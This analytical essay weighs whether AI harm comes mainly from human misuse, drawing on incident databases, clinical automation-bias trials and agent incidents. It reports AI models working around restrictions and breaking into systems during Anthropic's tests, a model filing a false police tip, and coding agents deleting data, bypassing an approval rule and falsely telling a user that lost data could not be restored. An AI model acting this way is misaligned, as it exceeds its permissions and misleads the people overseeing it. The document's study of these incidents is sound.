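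Anthropic calls the models' actions misaligned, but notes that the models kept trying to solve the exercise and sometimes tried to end the task. They pursued the goal people had given them, but by means those people would not have approved. Better information might not have stopped them, since Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 still attacked when a transcript was edited to make it clearer that the target was real, though it acknowledged a greater chance of doing real harm.

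So the premise is roughly right about the ultimate aims of weak systems. For the argument to work, it must also hold for means, because a system can do serious damage while faithfully pursuing someone's harmless goal. The models in these four incidents were also larger and more capable than those in many cheap products.

### The false police tip

One case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which belongs to what Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) calls its "small, fast model class". According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's job on 18 July 2026 was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. One of the pages belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders.

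The model filled in the form for one of the cases, though it had no information about it. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the message as "I may have information regarding this case". CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. The police found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and it had never reached an investigator.

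Nobody at Anthropic had asked for, written or approved a police tip. A person started the run, but the model then sent the tip to the police without any further human action. It didn't need a long plan, since it only had to fill in one form. The first check that made a difference was on the receiving side, where the tip ended up as spam.

The model's operators had told it to invent tasks, and inventing one for a page with a form on it is a fairly literal way to follow that instruction. The episode therefore doesn't show that the model had a purpose of its own involving the police. In effect, the operators had left it to choose the aims as well as do the work. They had also given it a live internet connection and sent it to pages chosen at random, so it seems that nobody had considered whether this site was suitable.

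The surest way to prevent the tip would have been a technical block on submitting forms, or a set of copied pages to practise on. Clearer instructions might also have worked. According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's report posted on a software developers' forum, Anthropic thinks some of the failures might not have happened if the tests had spelled out the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. The company adds that people give models vague tasks every day, so it doesn't rely on clear instructions alone.

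A model with better judgement would have been another remedy. Most people given the same vague assignment would realise that they shouldn't send the police a false lead about a murder. Morris and colleagues count knowing when to ask a human for help among the abilities a system needs at higher levels of autonomy, and this model had that autonomy but didn't know when to ask.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four types of behaviour: submitting a sensitive form, running commands on a server through a software flaw, accessing restricted data and evading the limits on a web tool. It describes the real-world impact as minimal. Most of the behaviour was what the company calls persistence, where the model "works around a restriction instead of stopping". That is a fault in the model, and Anthropic is changing its training to reduce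 it.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that Anthropic has also switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. The tools blocked every case in the report, but Anthropic already knew about those cases. Rijo also notes that the report omits the number of incidents found and the share of runs in which they occurred, so outsiders can't tell how unusual the tip was.

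The people who set up the run committed accidental misuse by the two-question test, because they permitted something they did not want. The model also performed badly. Morris and colleagues' claim holds up reasonably well if it means a person could have prevented the harm, but less well if it means weak systems cause harm only when a person prompts it.

### Whose conduct could have prevented the harm

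People build, sell and switch on every AI system, so in one sense all the harm from AI comes from human actions, at every level of capability. If this is all Morris and colleagues mean, their claim is true but useless.

The claim that risk comes mainly from people becomes more specific if one asks whose change of conduct would have prevented a particular harm. It could be the user, who asks for something or relies on the result; the deployer, who decides where the system runs and what it has permission to do; or the developer, who makes it. The change has to be one that the person could reasonably have made with what they knew at the time. "Never use AI" doesn't qualify, since it would prevent every harm that AI does. One must also separate a developer's decisions about release, instructions and testing from the quality of the system itself. Otherwise every malfunction would count as a human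 failing, because somebody could in principle have built a better system.

| Case | User or operator | Deployer | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud with a cloned voice | abandon the plan | check that the voice's owner has agreed | little, once a system can copy voices well |
| Knight Capital | act on the warning emails | check all eight servers, cap the number of orders | software without the unused function |
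| Break-ins during Anthropic's tests | no separate user | confirm that the test is offline | a model that stops when a target may be real |
| False police tip | no separate user | block the submission of forms | a model that doesn't make false reports |
| Uber crash | watch the road | leave the emergency brake on | software that is better at recognising pedestrians |

In all five cases, a fairly modest step by the deployer would have prevented the harm or made it less likely. Users had less control. The fraudster alone decided whether to attempt the fraud, but the tests that led to the break-ins and the police tip had no separate user. So the claim is more plausible if "human actions" includes what deployers do, and educating users would have achieved nothing in some of these cases. Five well-known examples can't establish what is typical, though.

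The table also shows that preventable causes overlap, which affects what it means for people to contribute "more" of the risk. Suppose investigators study 100 incidents and find that better conduct would have prevented 80 of them and a better system would have prevented 60. The numbers add up to more than 100 because either change alone would have prevented at least 40 of the same incidents. So we can't say that people caused 80% of the harm and machines the other 20%. But better conduct would still have prevented 20 more incidents than a better system, however large the overlap. Morris and colleagues' claim makes sense as a comparison of such totals, though counting incidents equally would ignore how serious each one was.

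### Harm that no single person could prevent

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that in many situations a change in one actor's behaviour would leave the level of risk basically unchanged, so the question of whose conduct would have prevented a harm often has no answer. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the railways of 1914. Interlocking timetables meant European states had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent account this helped turn a crisis into a world war. The trains worked properly and nobody misused them. They worry that AI could have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence. If it made missiles and submarines easier to track, a government with purely defensive motives might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, and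 the fighting might not involve any AI.

Something similar happened with simple trading programs in the flash crash of 2010. A joint report by two American financial regulators traced the crash to a mutual fund company that used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a rate based on trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders' programs bought the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and made the first program sell even faster. Prices began to recover after the exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds.

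If the fund company had set a minimum price, it might have prevented the crash that day. But other companies would still have been running fast programs that reacted to one another, and another large order might have set them off. Regulators responded with automatic trading pauses for individual stocks, which changed the conditions for everyone.

Structural harm is a serious problem for the claim if "human actions" means misuse, because structural harm can occur without anyone misusing anything. If "human actions" also includes competition between companies and states, the claim covers structural harm but is close to trivial again, because competition is always between people.

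Morris and colleagues cite Zwetsloot and Dafoe and discuss structural risks, but they associate these risks mainly with Expert AGI and above. The railways had no intelligence and the trading programs had very little, so there is no good reason to think that structural harm requires expert systems. However, Stein judges that structural risks from agents based on language models are still mostly theoretical. One possibility is an "agent bank run", in which many financial agents withdraw money at the same time.

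Some actors can change more than others. A small news site that stops promoting angry stories may lose its readers to a competitor, and those readers will be no calmer. A platform with a billion users could make a large difference on its own. Structural pressure explains why the platform's managers might not want to stop promoting such stories, but it doesn't show that they couldn't.

### How autonomy changes the proportions

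When a person requests each output and decides what to do with it, human conduct probably accounts for more of the preventable harm than the system does. The human share falls as people let systems do more before anyone checks, regardless of how capable the systems are.

Only the premise about long plans depends directly on capability. The people who set up a system decide whether it waits for a request and whether somebody has to accept its errors before they do harm. Whether it needs aims of its own also depends partly on the setup, because a vague task with wide permissions leaves it to choose what to do. Stockfish plays chess better than any human but does almost no harm, because it only suggests moves. Knight's program was far less sophisticated, but it lost hundreds of millions of dollars in less than an hour. Claude Haiku 4.5 is much safer when it answers a question about a police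 website than when it has permission to fill in the forms there.

Capability still affects risk indirectly. People hand over more work to systems that usually do it well, and check them less often. A more capable system can also do more with the same permissions.

People still contribute to harm when an AI has more autonomy, but they do so earlier, when they decide what it is permitted to do and know less about what will happen. Users have less influence over each result, and deployers and developers take on more responsibility for choices that affect thousands of results. The user of a well-run agent may have no sensible way to prevent an error that a spending limit or a block on sending email would have stopped.

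Malicious misuse is different because a criminal who delegates the work to an autonomous agent still intends the harm, so the human contribution remains large at every step of the scale. The shift therefore mainly concerns accidental and incidental misuse, where nobody wants the harm and a person who foresaw it might have stopped it.

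## What incident records show about causes

Public databases of AI incidents, compiled mostly from news reports, allow a rough test of Morris and colleagues' claim. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three of these databases into a set of 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. About a third came from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, whose editors review each entry. The rest came from an Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) monitor that groups news reports automatically.

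Allmendinger and colleagues sorted the incidents into seven risk areas. "Malicious actors and misuse" accounts for 43% of them and "AI system safety, failures and limitations" for 13%. These shares support the claim less strongly than they appear to, because human mistakes and system errors also turn up in the other five areas. A chatbot's false answer counts as misinformation if it misleads someone, while the safety area covers wrong actions, such as an agent deleting files. Over-reliance falls under human-computer interaction. The 13% figure therefore underestimates malfunctions, and the 43% figure leaves out most accidental and incidental misuse.

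The language model Claude Opus 5.5 did most of the coding. It read each record and the linked news articles, chose one main type of risk from a list of 24, and quoted the passage that supported its choice. Allmendinger and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two coders agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. On 100 incidents, agreement between the model and a human coder was 0.92 across the labels. A smaller model recoded a tenth of the incidents. Its agreement with Claude Opus 5.5 was 0.88 to 0.90 on the type of risk, but only 0.66 to 0.84 on who had deployed the system. These scores suggest that different coders can apply the rules in much the same way. But every coder relied on the same articles, so the scores don't show whether the journalists had the cause right.

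### How selection reverses the result

Allmendinger and colleagues studied whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm their AI later causes. They could match 1,901 of the incidents to filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In this smaller group the order is reversed, with system safety at 30% and malicious misuse at 8%.

The difference comes from the selection rule, which included an incident only if a company that provided or deployed the system files reports with the SEC. For 1,706 of the 3,828 malicious incidents, the records list no provider or deployer. A story about a cloned voice may not identify the product used, and a person who uses AI privately doesn't count as a deployer. OpenAI was also outside the group, although it has more recorded incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. When a car's driver-assistance system fails, by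 contrast, the carmaker is easy to identify. The percentages imply that the smaller group included about one in 25 malicious incidents, compared with about half of those in the safety area.

The full set of incidents is a better guide to causes than the matched incidents because it includes cases that don't involve a listed company, though it still depends on what journalists chose to report. Looking only at the matched incidents would make faulty systems seem a much bigger problem than malicious people.

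The codebook also required coders to decide whether the harm arose "within purpose", from using a system for what it is evidently for, or from "misuse", a use that departs from that purpose. The paper gives no totals for these labels, and a "within purpose" total would combine malfunctions with much accidental and incidental misuse.

### Who causes the harm and who suffers it

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) examined 499 incidents involving systems that produce text, images, audio or video. Two of the researchers coded the cases by hand and recorded every failure that contributed to each. In 301 incidents (60%), at least one failure involved how people used the system. Failures in development and testing contributed to 118 incidents, failures in design to 112 and failures in release to nine.

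Some of their more detailed categories correspond roughly to the three kinds of misuse. The numbers overlap because an incident can have several causes.

| What went wrong | Incidents | Nearest kind |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 198 | malicious misuse |
| Developers' collection and use of data | 86 | incidental misuse by the developer |
| Undisclosed or unwelcome use | 80 | mostly incidental misuse |
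| Hallucination (false claims presented as fact) | 56 | malfunction, often combined with accidental misuse |
| Improper use (professional work without proper checks) | 23 | mostly accidental misuse |
| Contested use | 7 | none, because it is unclear whether anyone used AI |

"Undisclosed or unwelcome use" is the hardest category to place. When a publisher replaces illustrators with an image generator, the illustrators' loss is a side effect of getting the pictures it wanted. A student who hands in a generated essay has to deceive the teacher about who wrote it, so this case is closer to malicious misuse.

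Most of the incidents harmed people or organisations that had not used the AI system, such as the subject of a fake pornographic image or a company tricked by an AI imitation of an executive. The most common causes of harm to these outsiders were malicious use and undisclosed or unwelcome use, while the most common cause of harm to users was hallucination. Making chatbots more accurate would therefore mainly protect their users and do little for most of the victims in these records.

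Li and colleagues also found cases that required both a human and a technical cause. When court filings contained claims invented by chatbots, the researchers recorded both a hallucination by the system and improper use by the person who failed to check them. Such cases count towards both the human and technical totals.

Malice seems to matter more for some types of AI than for others. In an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds, Velázquez and colleagues found that most of the harm was not malicious and that most of it fell on the person dealing directly with the system. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast with their own findings to generative AI. In their data, malicious use was the leading failure for systems that produce images, audio or video, while hallucination was common for those that produce text.

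### Intention and cause

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* presents results from the AI Incident Tracker, which applies a language model to 1,600 reports from the AI Incident Database. About half of the incidents were intentional, and malicious actors were the largest area of risk, followed by system safety. The share of intentional incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share that the tracker attributes to humans instead of AI. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents.

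The tracker uses "intentional" in Slattery and colleagues' broad sense, which can include foreseen side effects. That may be one reason its figure is higher than the 43% in Allmendinger and colleagues' set and the 40% in Li and colleagues'. The three results are fairly close, but all three projects drew on the AI Incident Database, so the results are not independent.

The AI Incident Database publishes another automatic classification, undated, with very different results. It covers 988 incidents, so it is probably older than the tracker's figures. In it, 560 incidents are unintentional and 416 are intentional, and the main cause is AI in 699 and humans in only 281. Taken at face value, these figures would count heavily against Morris and colleagues.

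There are more intentional incidents than human-caused ones, and only eight incidents have a main cause that is neither human nor AI, so at least 127 must be labelled both intentional and mainly caused by AI. It is unlikely that this many systems set out to do harm on their own. The category for AI as a cause includes "generating harmful content", so the classifier may well have attributed many deepfakes to the software that made them rather than to the person who asked for them. Readers can learn little from a "main cause" label unless the coding rules specify how to classify incidents in which an AI system carries out a person's instructions.

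### Incidents involving children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assigns one main failure to each of 1,331 reported incidents involving children. The largest group, with 779 incidents (59%), is failures in how organisations deployed and governed AI. Snap, for example, put its chatbot My AI into an app popular with teenagers, where it discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Misuse accounts for 297 incidents (22%), of which 228 were malicious. The rest were technical failures (196) and failures in handling private data (59).

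These figures give little support to the claim that misuse is the main problem, at least if "misuse" means harmful acts by users. The claim is much better supported if it also covers the decisions of companies and institutions, since deployment failures and misuse together make up 81% of the incidents. Some of the deployment failures, though, concern a product's design as well as the decision to release it.

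Choosing one main failure per incident also hides part of the human contribution. Jiao and colleagues describe an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore that mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, leading armed police to handcuff a student. They code this as a technical failure, but note that nobody had to confirm the alarm before the police responded. Coders also found it hard to tell improper use from malicious use. Their agreement on the type of failure was 0.67 on a scale where researchers usually want at least 0.80 for firm conclusions, and Jiao and colleagues call these results provisional.

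### Incidents involving agents

Deepfakes and scams make up much of the malicious total in *Whose Risks Count?* and the MIT tracker. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) leaves out deepfakes and contains 487 records about AI agents and other autonomous systems, disclosed from 2022 to September 2026. The agent itself acted in 380 of the records, while a person acted on an AI's output in only 36. The AI system was the target in most of the others.

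The records include 285 researchers' demonstrations and privately reported security flaws, only five of which involved real harm. Of the 184 records with real harm, 92 were attacks and 87 were failures with no adversary, so malice was still the more common cause, but only narrowly. Among generative systems that took actions themselves, there were 44 attacks and 34 such failures.

A failure without an adversary may result from how people set up the system, not only from a malfunction. A coding agent that deletes a live database may have ignored an instruction, but somebody also gave it permission to delete the database. The registry doesn't separate these two causes, and its records of what access agents had are too incomplete to analyse.

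Kumar and colleagues conclude that their figures show no effect of autonomy. Real harm occurred in 54% of the records for fully autonomous generative systems and 8% of those for assistants, but 76 of the 83 assistant records are demonstrations or reported flaws, which hardly ever involve real harm. The figures also call for caution because the second reviewer, who checked every label, could see the first reviewer's choices, so there is no independent measure of agreement, and because the researchers' employer sells security products for agents.

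### Harm that nobody reports

An incident enters these databases only if someone notices the harm, connects it with AI and makes it public. Li and colleagues think deepfake impersonation may be overreported because it is sensational and easy to understand. They expect unauthorised AI use by employees and students to be underreported because the users have a reason to hide it. Companies also have little incentive to publish faults they find in their own tests. Allmendinger and colleagues add that the databases' reliance on the media favours incidents at large, English-speaking organisations.

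Recorded incidents are very few compared with everyday uses of AI. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counts 148 additions to the AI Incident Database from May to July 2026, fewer than two a day worldwide. People surely lose money or time because of a chatbot's bad advice far more often than that.

A moderate bias in reporting could reverse the main result. In Allmendinger and colleagues' full set, malicious incidents outnumber those in the safety area by about 3.3 to one. If a malicious incident were about 3.3 times as likely to be reported as a system failure, the two would actually be equally common. None of these studies measures the size of the bias, but a factor of three seems quite possible between, for example, a fake video of a politician and an agent that deletes someone's holiday photos.

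Nobody counts all the uses of AI, so incident records can't show how likely a given use is to cause harm. Malicious uses could be a very small share of the total and still produce most of the reports. The counts also don't measure how much damage was done, because a fraud campaign with thousands of victims may be a single record, just like one wrong answer in court.

The records probably capture malicious misuse best, because it often has an identifiable victim and crimes attract news coverage. But much small-scale fraud must go unreported, and victims may not realise that the voice on the phone was artificial. Accidental misuse enters the records mainly when a court, a regulator or an angry customer makes the mistake public, so they miss cases where a worker spots a chatbot's error late and quietly repairs the damage.

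Incidental misuse is probably the worst covered in incident records. Users got what they wanted, so they have no reason to complain, and the harm may build up too slowly to be recorded as an incident. Li and colleagues give declining critical thinking and psychological isolation as examples, and Jiao and colleagues add children's growing dependence on a chatbot. Some side effects are recorded when they are sudden and easy to measure. For example, Allmendinger and colleagues include a 2024 change to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%.

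### Disagreement about severity

Since the claim concerns risk, the severity of the incidents matters as well as their number. Severity is harder to code than cause. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified the same ten incidents. They rated the severity of ten types of harm in each, and their agreement was only 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on the level of risk under the EU AI Act was 0.56.

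With ten incidents, these scores are very uncertain, and the reviewers may have disagreed partly because the reports were incomplete. The pilot does give some support to the figures on intent. The team compared eight language models with the labels the reviewers had settled on after discussion. Cause and intent were the easiest part of the task, and every model agreed with those labels more closely than the reviewers had agreed with each other. The tracker is therefore safer to use for counting how many reported incidents were intentional than for judging whether the intentional ones did more damage.

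### A test without capability levels

Few incident records describe how capable the system was, and a news story may not even name the model. None of these studies breaks down causes by Morris and colleagues' levels. Allmendinger and colleagues' codebook covers the technique a system used and how much a person supervised it, but not how well the system performed compared with skilled people.

This is a small problem for most of the incidents, because the systems were almost certainly below Expert AGI. The records go back to 2016, long before any general system came near that level, and narrow systems such as image generators and driver-assistance software fall below it by definition. The records lack a comparison group, so they can offer evidence that, below expert level, people contribute more than systems do, but not that the balance changes above it.

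Changes over time don't fill this gap. The tracker's human share rose from 2021 to 2025 as AI became more capable, while the share of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness fell. Better systems would produce this pattern if they failed less often and were more useful to criminals, but so would a surge in reported deepfakes, even if systems failed as often as before, because shares must add up to 100%.

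On balance, the records favour the claim if "human actions" includes the decisions of developers and deployers. They support a narrower claim about malicious users for generated images, audio and video, where malicious use is the leading reported cause. In incidents involving agents, attacks and failures without an attacker are about equally common. In incidents involving children's use of AI, the conduct of companies and institutions appears more often than malice.

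## Accidental misuse: trusting, asking and permitting wrongly

Experiments show accidental misuse more clearly than incident records do, because researchers can plant an error and count how many people act on it.

Believing, asking for and permitting the wrong thing lead to harm in different ways, and each leaves a different last chance to prevent it.

| Person's error | What happens next | Last good chance to prevent harm |
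|---|---|---|
| Believes a false output | the person acts on it or passes it on | checking the output before using it |
| Gives an unclear or incomplete instruction | the system fills the gap with a guess, and the result looks finished | comparing the result with what the person wanted |
| Grants too much access | the agent changes or deletes something outside the task | limiting the access beforehand, since the action may be irreversible |

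### Automation bias

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, defines automation bias as the tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding information that contradicts them. Automation bias, first described in aviation, is a form of over-reliance, which means trusting a system more than its accuracy justifies. A driver who follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign shows automation bias. Someone who repeats a chatbot's doubtful claim without checking it is also over-relying on the chatbot, though they had no contrary evidence to ignore.

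The review describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. All of them could see the image and could have disagreed with the suggestion. Doctors may respond differently to a product they know from daily work.

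Checking tends to decline as a system improves, partly because people get worse at finding things that rarely turn up. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people looked for tools in pictures resembling baggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

Some of the decline in checking is sensible. Suppose a check takes five minutes and catches 75% of errors, and each uncaught error wastes an hour. If 20% of outputs are wrong, a check saves nine minutes on average (60 × 0.20 × 0.75), so it is worth doing. If 5% are wrong, it saves just over two minutes, and someone who stops checking isn't over-relying on the system. But if an uncaught error wastes 20 hours, the same check saves 45 minutes on average even at a 5% error rate, and skipping it is unwise. People are most likely to misjudge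 this when they have never seen a serious error, or when somebody else would lose the time.

### The arithmetic of checking

The share of outputs that are wrong without the user noticing is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors the user misses. The figures below are invented to show how the two interact.

| Outputs that are wrong | Errors that users catch | Errors that get through per 1,000 outputs |
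|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75% | 50 |
| 10% | 40% | 60 |
| 5% | 60% | 20 |
| 5% | 10% | 45 |

If 20% of a system's outputs are wrong and users catch 75% of the errors, 5% of outputs are uncaught errors. If a better system gets only 5% wrong but users catch just 10% of those errors, 4.5% of outputs are uncaught errors. The better system makes a quarter as many errors but does nearly as much harm. Users also catch only 5 errors per 1,000 outputs instead of 150, so they are rarely reminded that the system can be wrong.

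More errors get through than before only if the share that users miss grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. Suppose the error rate is 20% and users catch 75% of errors, so that 5% of outputs contain an error users miss. If the error rate falls to 5%, that figure can't rise, even if users stop checking altogether. But if the error rate only halves, to 10%, and users catch just 40% of errors, it rises to 6%.

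Wolfe's results suggest that a fall in checking from 75% to 10% would be unusually steep. In that experiment, the share of tools missed rose about fourfold while the tools became 50 times rarer, so the searchers missed far fewer tools overall. But the participants had to look at every picture, and a busy office worker can skip the check. People also give a better system more work. If they use it for 2,000 outputs instead of 1,000, a rate of 4.5% means 90 errors, compared with 50 under the older system.

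### Fabricated citations

Lawyers have provided the best-documented cases of people believing a wrong output. Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, describes Mata v. Avianca, a 2023 New York case in which two lawyers used ChatGPT for research and filed a document citing at least six nonexistent court decisions. When the other side and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm.

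The lawyers' initial trust in ChatGPT was accidental misuse. The judge found that they later acted in bad faith and made misleading statements to the court, which is closer to malicious misuse.

By November 2026, the database held 2,334 cases (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The database is mostly limited to cases where a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it leaves out fakes that nobody noticed. Charlotin doesn't think the number is large, all things considered.

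A lawyer may know that chatbots invent cases and still misunderstand a particular product. Brinsa's commentary *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes how outside counsel for the insurer State Farm admitted that non-existent authorities appeared across eight court filings. The lawyer who had used the AI said she believed it was connected to her firm's subscription to Westlaw, a legal database, and checked its own citations. She was wrong, and a general warning that AI makes mistakes would probably not have helped, since she thought this tool had already dealt with the problem.

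Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look up each other's citations, but readers of scientific papers seldom look up references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimates that 146,932 references in 2025 alone were to non-existent works. Journals and the sites that host draft papers caught only a fraction of them. A fake reference usually does less damage than a fake precedent, but these figures suggest that the court database gives a poor idea of how often people pass on invented sources.

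### Doctors and patients given faulty advice

Even for a doctor, a wrong diagnosis can be harder to recognise than a false citation, which anyone can look up. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, which included evaluating its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since superseded. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

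The doctors given the faulty recommendations averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. These scores cover all six cases, so the gap on the three with planted errors was probably larger. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better with no advice at all.

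Years of practice may protect doctors better than a short course does. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) tested how 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians responded to AI diagnoses of skin conditions. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes the results, which appeared in Nature Medicine in August 2026. Explanations written by a language model raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. If both figures are on the same scale, the explanations raise lay people's accuracy overall only when the AI is right more than about 62% of the time (21 ÷ (13 + 21)).

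The physicians' accuracy stayed about the same even when bad advice came with a convincing explanation. Medical students given the same task deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than experienced doctors did. The physicians also deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. This may help explain why the doctors in Pakistan did worse, since they could consult the recommendations whenever they liked, but the two studies differ in many other ways.

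*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found a similar pattern in earlier studies. Wrong advice often lowered performance, and experts were less likely to follow it. People agreed with wrong recommendations less often than with correct ones, so they did not accept advice blindly. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised study in which AI made suggestions during the consultation. Doctors agreed with wrong suggestions more often when they could see them, but the difference was not statistically significant.

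Citations make an answer easier to check, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, first on their own and then after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 correct ones.

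Whether physicians switched from a correct answer to a wrong one depended heavily on how they interpreted the sources. When the AI was wrong and a physician who had been right saw no support for its answer in the citations, the physician kept the correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. That fell to eight of 23 when at least one citation seemed to support the AI. These numbers are small, and because the physicians judged the citations themselves, those who were already unsure may have been readier to see support in them. Still, people are usually advised to check an AI's sources, and someone who misreads them has done that check.

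AI explanations may help beginners too little to offset this risk. In a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found that misleading explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. After misleading explanations, the students' confidence didn't reliably distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones, so if they had double-checked only when unsure, they would have missed many errors.

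### Asking without saying enough

A system can also give a reasonable answer to the wrong question. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists unclear tasks among the conditions that lead to incidents. It contrasts asking for "a concise summary", which people can interpret differently, with asking for a three-sentence summary. A user who asks for a concise summary often has a definite length in mind and doesn't realise that the wording leaves it open.

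The consequences can be serious in medicine, where patients may not know which details matter. In a randomised trial published in Nature Medicine in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant read a description of a medical situation written by doctors, then had to name the likely conditions and choose what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all now superseded. A control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

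When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

Some of the gap came from what people typed. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues examined closely, the participant's first message contained only part of the relevant information. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two people described similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain, and one was told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

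Incomplete questions explain only part of the gap. The models often mentioned a relevant condition during the conversation, but participants left it out of their final answers. They had to pick it out from incorrect suggestions and lacked the medical knowledge to do so. The models were also partly at fault, since a doctor who heard half the symptoms would ask about the rest.

A newer model might do much better by asking more questions, so the Oxford trial is weak evidence about the chatbots of late 2026. The experiments by Xu and colleagues don't settle whether it would, because they tested how people respond to a diagnosis, not how well they describe a problem. The trial still shows that a model's score on a complete, well-written case can greatly overstate how much it helps someone who has to supply the facts.

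### Agents that delete data

An unclear request is more dangerous when the system can act on its guess. In July 2025, company founder Jason Lemkin was building software with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the live database. It then told him, falsely, that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it. If he had believed the agent, the data might have been lost permanently.

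A similar case is incident 1433 in the AI Incident Database. A user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reported that he asked its agent to clear a project's cache of temporary files and it wiped an entire drive. The agent had run a deletion command on the top level of the drive instead of the project's folder. The user had chosen a setting that let the agent run commands without asking for approval each time.

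The person made an error if the damage required more access than the agent needed for its task, and the agent made one if it did something that a sensible reading of its instructions ruled out. In both incidents, the agent acted outside its instructions, and narrower access or a required approval would have stopped it.

The agent was more clearly at fault in the Replit case, because Lemkin had explicitly forbidden changes. His mistake was to rely on a written instruction to protect a database that the agent could still delete. But Replit had designed the product so that the agent could reach live data, and it did not start separating live databases from development databases until after the incident, so much of the error over permission was the company's. The Antigravity user had more control, since he could have kept the approval step, though someone who asks an agent to clear a cache has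 little reason to expect to lose a drive.

Professional engineers make this mistake too. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon's agent Kiro, while fixing a bug in 2025, took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. The agent had inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed a rule that two people must approve such changes. Amazon blamed user error in configuring access controls, which explains why the agent was able to make the change but not why it chose to.

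Ezell and colleagues point out that investigators often lack the information to divide responsibility in this way. Public reports seldom include the exact instructions, the agent's written reasoning or a log of its actions. Without the instructions, nobody can tell whether a user asked for the wrong thing or the agent misread a clear request.

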